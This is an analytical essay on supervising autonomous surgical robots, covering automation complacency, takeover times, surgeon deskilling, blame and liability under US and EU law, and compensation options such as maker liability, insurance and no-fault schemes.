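People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, cites several studies in which people couldn't sustain efficient attention for hours.

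A reliable machine makes this worse because its supervisor comes to expect no failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and beginners become complacent.

If a robot makes a dangerous error in a fraction *e* of operations and the surgeon catches a share *s* of those errors in time, the injury rate is *e*(1 − *s*). If *e* is 1%, the surgeon has to catch 70% of the errors to bring injuries down to the 0.3% assumed for human surgeons. A surgeon who supervised 100 operations a year would see about one error a year. If engineers cut *e* to 0.1%, the robot would be safer than human surgeons even without supervision, but the same surgeon would see an error only once in ten years and would probably be poor at catching it. Supervision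 therefore becomes less effective as robots become safer. Patients also need it less by then, but the surgeon still has to answer for the rare error.

Researchers in Berlin and Leipzig have tested a modest kind of surgical automation, a drill that stops automatically near anatomy it mustn't touch. Fourteen medical students and new doctors each removed bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull, once with the automatic stop and once without. Three damaged a large vein without the stop, and none did with it. But they took 100 minutes with the stop and 64 without. When the researchers interrupted them to ask three questions about the anatomy in front of them, they averaged 1.0 correct answers with the stop and 1.6 without.

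The evidence for a loss of awareness is weak, because three other measures of awareness showed no clear difference and the drill's many false alarms were distracting. The participants also held the drill throughout, and a surgeon who only watched might lose track of more.

Surgeons can also be too ready to accept a machine's reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a September 2026 review, describes an experiment in which surgeons rated five language models' answers about 15 difficult heart operations. After reading experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% in the other direction. These models are out of date, but better ones may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

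Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI's assessments of breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the AI was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

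### How long a takeover takes

Surgeons who notice an error still need time to act. Experiments on surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot are scarce, so the best figures come from studies of driving. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) describes a simulator test in which drivers were warned either five or seven seconds before a hazard. Those warned five seconds ahead reacted faster but took over less well.

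Drivers do much worse without a warning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which 75% of participants couldn't keep the car in its lane when the automation switched itself off silently. Even drivers who are watching the road need time to understand the situation and choose what to do.

A surgeon taking over from a robot has an advantage over a driver taking over a car at speed, because the robot can often stop and wait. But the surgeon may have to work out what the robot has already cut, in tissue it has rearranged. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 paper on supervisory work, explains that people who have been watching a machine may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response.

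In the invented log of a cut bile duct, the scissors closed in 0.3 seconds, too fast for any surgeon to stop them, however well trained. A robot that paused for ten seconds before each irreversible cut would give the surgeon a real chance to intervene, but a surgeon who has approved 500 correct cuts may approve the next one without looking closely.

Engineers can also program the robot to request help when its estimated uncertainty is high. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) argues that leaving supervisors to decide when to intervene places a large burden on them, because they must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. Requests for help reduce that burden but can't catch mistakes the robot makes when its estimated uncertainty is low.

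### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A surgeon who takes over from a robot also has to be able to finish the operation, which is harder after years of watching the robot do it. The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out adenomas. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it before and after its introduction.

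The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but AI may not have caused all of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about the cause in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study included 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI and 1,382 from the three months after, counting those done with AI, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, adds seasonal changes and differences between patients as possible explanations.

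Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, though the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The results don't rule out a moderate loss, since the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24%. The Polish doctors also still had AI on other days, which might have made them less watchful without it.

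The two studies make deskilling a reasonable worry but don't establish that it happens. Both concern AI that only points things out. A robot that performed the operation would take away much more practice and leave its supervisor the hardest cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the difficult parts, for which they are then out of practice.

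The gallbladder robot in the earlier example hands over 143 of every 1,000 operations. A surgeon with 100 patients a year would take over about 14 times, and only about five of those patients would have anatomy that the robot couldn't manage. At that rate, a trainee would need ten years to reach the 143 gallbladder removals that US residents now log on average. *The digital scalpel*, an August 2026 commentary, says that training programmes must preserve basic operating skills because AI won't always be available. Hospitals could reserve some operations for surgeons to do by hand, but if the robot were safer, those patients would bear a risk for the benefit of others. Simulators would be fairer if they were realistic enough.

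### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a supervisor who takes the blame for a machine's failure because they were the nearest human, though they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, except that the person protects the reputation of the technology.

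One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots about four minutes to understand what was happening. They made serious mistakes, but years of automation had left them poorly prepared, with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

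Another case shows how the law can treat a person supervising a machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

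The driver was careless and deserved some of the blame. But people predictably stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and Uber chose to rely on one person's attention as the last safeguard. A maker or hospital that relies on a surgeon in the same way shares responsibility for the result.

Surgeons are especially exposed to this kind of blame because medical boards can discipline a surgeon but not a robot. Blaming the surgeon can also put later patients at risk, because if an investigation ends with the finding that the surgeon should have pressed stop sooner, the robot's fault remains in every other copy.

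### One injury at two levels of autonomy

Suppose a robot cuts a patient's common bile duct, and the patient needs major surgery to repair it. At level 2, the surgeon exposes the anatomy and marks a duct, and the robot clips and cuts it at the mark. At level 4, the robot exposes the anatomy, identifies the duct and cuts it while the surgeon watches.

In an American malpractice claim, the patient has to show that the surgeon owed them proper care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon, and so caused the injury. An injured duct alone doesn't prove negligence. The patient can also sue the hospital and the maker, on different grounds.

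| | Level 2: the surgeon marks the duct | Level 4: the robot identifies the duct |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Marked a duct that a competent surgeon would not have marked | Chose an unsuitable patient, supervised without proper training, or missed an error that there was time to stop |
| Hospital | Maintained the robot badly or let an untrained surgeon use it | The same, or kept using the robot after bad results, or had one surgeon supervise two robots at once |
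| Maker | Sold a robot that missed the mark because of a defect | Sold software that chose the wrong duct because of a defect, or didn't warn about anatomy it handles badly |

Liability at level 2 is familiar. If the surgeon marked the wrong duct, the robot was only the instrument, and the patient's lawyers would ask whether the surgeon had obtained the critical view of safety. If the surgeon marked the right duct but the robot cut elsewhere, the lawyers would pursue the maker, and perhaps the hospital if it had neglected maintenance.

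At level 4, the surgeon may have a good defence if the cut took 0.3 seconds and nothing looked wrong beforehand, because no competent surgeon could have prevented it. The patient might still argue that the surgeon should have seen the robot pulling too hard 30 seconds earlier. Overruling the robot may not protect the surgeon from liability either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public did not judge doctors less liable for a bad outcome when the doctors had rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

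Whether the hospital is liable depends partly on whether it employs the surgeon. An employer usually answers for its staff's negligence, but many American surgeons are independent contractors, so a patient may have to prove that the hospital itself did something wrong. As robots become more autonomous, hospitals make more of the decisions that could be negligent, such as when to install an update and how many robots a surgeon may supervise.

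In many states, a patient who sues the maker over the robot's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A pause before each cut and a limit on how hard the robot may pull would be obvious candidates. The patient would need the audit trail and expensive experts to make this case, and the maker would probably argue that the surgeon should have intervened. Since *Taylor*, a maker in Washington state must also warn the hospital. But Hashimoto and colleagues point out that suppliers of AI can use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to allocate risk, so the maker's contract with the hospital may already have shifted the cost.

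### When FDA approval blocks a claim

An American patient may be unable to sue the maker over the robot's design, depending on how the robot reached the market. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The US Supreme Court has ruled on whether a patient's claim under state law amounts to such a requirement.

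In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal law mostly does not block patients' state-law claims against the makers of devices with 510(k) clearance. Lora Lohr's pacemaker had failed and she needed emergency surgery. The Court reasoned that the FDA had assessed whether the pacemaker was equivalent to older devices and had not required any particular design for safety, so a claim that the design was unsafe didn't conflict with a federal requirement.

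In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for devices with premarket approval. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's heart artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. The FDA had approved that specific catheter as safe and effective, and Medtronic needed the agency's permission to make any design change that affected safety. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that a jury verdict against the approved design or label would impose a requirement different from the FDA's, so federal law blocked the claim.

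A patient can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking the FDA's requirements, for example by building the device differently from the approved design. The patient can also sue the surgeon and the hospital. The law is less clear for De Novo devices, because the FDA's special conditions for such a device might count as federal requirements.

If autonomous functions mean that a robot needs premarket approval, these rules could give its maker more protection from lawsuits just as the surgeon loses control over the operation. A patient injured by a level 4 robot might have no claim against the maker because the FDA had approved the software, and none against the surgeon because nobody could have reacted in time. The patient's lawyers would also have reason to exaggerate the surgeon's fault, since only the surgeon and the hospital would be left to sue. The surgeon could then be blamed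 for a failure they had little control over, as Elish describes.

The Court's majority made a serious argument that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. Premarket approval also requires much better evidence than clearance does. But a clinical trial before approval can easily miss an injury that affects one patient in 1,000, and lawsuits are one way to uncover such injuries. Congress could restore these claims by amending the 1976 law, though a 2009 bill to do so failed.

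### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union is making it easier to claim against makers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Robots sold earlier generally remain under a 1985 directive, which doesn't make clear whether software counts as a product.

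Under the new directive, software, including AI, is a product. The maker can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, and for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The maker of a surgical robot therefore couldn't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when the hospital bought it.

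The patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent, but must still prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps with the proof in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
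- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Patients normally have ten years from the product's sale to bring a claim, or up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The surgeon's mistakes don't reduce what the maker owes the patient, though the maker may be able to recover part of it from the surgeon or hospital.

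These rules would leave the patient with the cut duct much better off than if they had to reconstruct the robot's decision from outside. Missing records may still cause trouble, because the AI Act's logging duties don't cover medical devices until August 2028. A maker that kept poor logs before then would not have broken that rule.

Even with better evidence, a patient injured by a robot could get nothing under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a robot that injures one patient in 1,000 where surgeons injure three might well meet that standard. The directive also doesn't cover negligence by surgeons or hospitals, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims easier when AI was involved, but dropped it in 2025.

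### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is moral as well as legal. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Engineers can't fully predict a machine that learns, and its operator can't control each decision. If it causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

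Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the officer didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought that somebody must be responsible for deaths in a just war, so using such weapons would be wrong.

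In surgery, the argument is strongest about blame. In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (2019), O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues divide responsibility for surgical robots into accountability, liability and culpability, and find culpability the least clear. They note that robots can't understand blame or sanctions, and expect culpability to remain with a human operator for now. It would be unfair to blame an operator who had no real chance to intervene.

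In many cases where nobody seems responsible for the harm, a closer look would find someone who may be. In the invented log, somebody set the alarm to sound below 70% confidence, somebody decided that the robot needn't pause, and somebody approved version 3.2 for release. Any of these people may have been careless, even though none could have predicted that cut. There is a true gap in responsibility only when everyone took reasonable care and the robot still did harm.

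Even then, a person or company can accept responsibility beforehand. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone of high rank agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of using it. Volvo made a similar promise in 2015, when it said it would accept full liability for its cars when they drove themselves. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance.

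Critics can fairly reply that promising to answer for harm doesn't make anyone guilty of it. A chief executive who signs such an agreement hasn't wronged the patient whom the robot injures three years later. This matters less to most patients than to philosophers, because patients need an explanation, money to live on and an assurance that the fault won't injure someone else. A company can owe them all three without being to blame. Some patients will still want someone to blame, but when everyone was careful there may be no one, as is the case now after an unavoidable complication.

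An advance agreement has to be specific, though. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) argue that surgeons, staff, robots and makers will increasingly share performance and oversight, which makes it less clear who is responsible. They propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms that traders use to settle when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. A hospital and a maker could use such terms to agree who tests each update and who answers for the robot while it is cutting. The patient isn't a party to that contract, so it should settle only how the hospital and maker divide the cost of compensation, not whether the patient receives it.

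### Comparing the remedies

The existing malpractice system sets a low standard for any replacement. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2% of New York hospital patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. The 1,452 American claims examined by David Studdert and colleagues (2006) took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and lawyers, experts and administration cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no clear link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

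The law could make the surgeon answer for harm done by a robot at autonomy levels 0 to 2, make the maker answer at levels 4 and 5, and split liability between them at level 3. The maker is best placed to fix the software, so it most needs a financial reason to do so. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does something similar for self-driving cars by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

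It would be better to base liability on who controlled the step that caused the injury, which an audit trail could show, than on fixed levels of autonomy. Fixed levels would give makers a reason to call a robot "surgeon-guided" however much it did on its own. The maker should remain liable after the robot hands control to the surgeon if the surgeon has too little time to act.

Holding the maker liable does little for a patient if the maker is bankrupt. The EU already requires device makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the company's size. A stronger rule would require insurance and let the patient claim directly from the insurer. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A hospital's insurer could do the same after a robotic operation,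 so the patient wouldn't have to wait while the surgeon and the maker blamed each other.

Insurers would find surgical robots harder to cover than surgeons, because one bad update can injure many patients at once. In the earlier example, an update raised injuries across 100 hospitals from about three a week to 20. If each injury cost $500,000, the extra claims would total about $8.5 million a week. An insurer would want tests before each update and the power to require hospitals to switch the robot off. Both could also help patients.

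A no-fault compensation scheme pays patients for injuries from treatment whether or not anyone was negligent. New Zealand has one, and in return patients there generally can't sue for compensation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) argues for extending such schemes because of medical AI. Clinicians tend to accept a computer's advice, especially when they are busy, and training can reduce this tendency but not reliably remove it, so it is hard to say when following bad advice is negligent. The argument is at least as strong for a surgeon supervising a robot with half a second to react.

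No-fault compensation is also the only one of these remedies sure to cover a patient injured by a robot that was neither defective nor badly supervised. A levy on each operation could fund it. With an injury rate of 0.3% and an average payment of $500,000, the levy would be $1,500 (0.003 × $500,000), plus administrative costs. If every maker paid the same levy, the scheme would do little to encourage safety. If the levy depended on each robot's injury record, a maker that halved its injury rate would save $750 per operation, or $7.5 million a year on 10,000 operations.

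The table compares what each remedy would do after an injury.

| Remedy | Explanation | Compensation | Deterrence | Removal from practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claim against the surgeon | Sometimes, if the case goes far enough | Slow, and only for negligence | Weak on current evidence | No, though a payment may alert a medical board |
| Liability of the maker | Good if courts can order the release of logs | Good if the robot was defective and the maker can pay | Probably the strongest, because the maker controls the design | Indirect: the maker may withdraw a costly product |
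| Compulsory insurance | Poor: the insurer may keep its findings private | Reliable once someone is liable | Depends on whether premiums follow the robot's record | Indirect: the insurer may refuse cover |
| No-fault scheme | Poor unless the scheme also investigates | Broadest, and usually fastest | Weak with a flat levy, better with one that follows the record | No |

Maker liability and no-fault compensation are the best combination. A no-fault scheme could pay the patient within months, then recover the money from the maker if the robot turned out to be defective. In the United States, this would work for robots with premarket approval only if Congress changed the law that protects their makers.

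None of these remedies directly stops an unsafe robot from operating. New Zealand deals with this by having a commissioner investigate complaints and councils discipline clinicians, both separately from payment. A payment scheme for robotic surgery would have to pass every claim to a body with the power to suspend the software. It should also forbid settlements that keep secret how the robot failed, because a maker could otherwise pay one patient generously while other hospitals kept using the same version.
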